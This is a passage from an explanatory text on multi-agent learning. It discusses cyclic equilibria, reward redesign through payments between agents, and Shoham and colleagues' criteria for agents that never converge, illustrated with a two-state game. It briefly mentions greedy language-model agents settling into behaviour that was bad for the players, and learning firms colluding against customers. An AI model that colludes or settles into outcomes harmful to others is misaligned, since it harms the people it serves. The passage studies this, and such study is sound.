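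Regularization, such as softmax replies, ends the cycle but makes the policies slightly wrong, and lowering the temperature to correct them can restart the cycle. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Leonardos and Piliouras that changing the amount of exploration can abruptly alter the number and stability of equilibria, with no limit on the possible loss of performance. A developer who gradually reduces exploration therefore has to repeat the tests at the final setting.

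**Redesigning the rewards** can remove the cycle itself. Suppose player 1 pays player 2 0.3 each time player 2 keeps in state 2. Send/keep is then an equilibrium, value iteration from zero reaches those choices at the second sweep and stays there, and both players do better than in the original equilibrium. A payment slightly above 2/7 is enough, but a payment of 0.25 leaves the cycle in place, so the designer needs to know the rewards quite accurately. Hammond and colleagues list scaling such payments between agents to the most capable models as a promising direction.

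A simpler redesign gives all agents the same reward, but greedy opponents can exploit agents trained this way, as they did in Trust-and-Split.

### Whether agents need to settle at all

All these remedies assume that learning ought to settle. Shoham and colleagues question this assumption. They argue that the purpose of the learning determines whether we should be disturbed when learners fail to reach an equilibrium.

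Shoham and colleagues distinguish five purposes for studying multi-agent learning. Researchers who use learning to compute an equilibrium need it to converge. Those who want to describe how people or animals learn need a rule that matches observed behaviour, whether or not it converges. Others ask which learning rules are best responses to each other. Engineers who control a whole team care about the team's results, and equilibrium matters little to them because the agents can't deviate from their instructions. The last group designs a single agent to earn a high reward among other learners. For this group, Shoham and colleagues say, convergence "is not a goal in and of itself".

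Shoham and colleagues' example for the last purpose is a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants. The equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against everyone, so it is a poor way to win a tournament. The champion said he won by reading his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues present the example with some humour, and they expect two programs to approach the equilibrium if they play each other for long enough. They argue more broadly that equilibrium is a weaker guide in complex games, where no player can consider every possible strategy.

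Stone (2007) argues in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can describe.

Results here and in earlier sections support part of this argument. The greedy language models settled into behavior that was bad for the players, and Possnig's colluding firms settled into behavior that could be bad for customers. In the two-state game, both players earn more on average in a cyclic equilibrium than in the stationary one. A system that keeps adapting may therefore serve its users better than one that has stopped at a bad equilibrium.

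But a developer still needs some standard for releasing an agent that never settles. Bowling and Veloso proposed that a learner should always converge to a stationary policy, and that this policy should be a best response if the opponent's policy also becomes stationary. Shoham and colleagues object that many opponents never become stationary, and the second requirement then demands nothing. They prefer three requirements from their own work, none of which mentions convergence:

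- Against a chosen class of opponents, the agent earns close to the most possible.
- Against any other opponent, it earns at least about what it could guarantee itself.
- Against copies of itself, it performs well.

Player 1 in the two-state game can guarantee a value of 4 from state 1 by always keeping. An agent that always sends fails the second requirement, because it gets nothing if player 2 sends too. An agent that tries sending and quickly goes back to keeping when player 2 exploits it could meet it, even if it never stops switching between the two.

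Powers and Shoham proved that one algorithm meets all three requirements in two-player repeated games when the chosen opponents have stationary strategies. Later work covered opponents that react to recent play, and games with more players. These proofs don't cover games with several states, so developers of agents for Markov games have to test whether their agents meet the requirements. The proofs also concern an agent's overall payoff, and an agent that does well on average can still, during one phase of a cycle, fail the people who depend on it.
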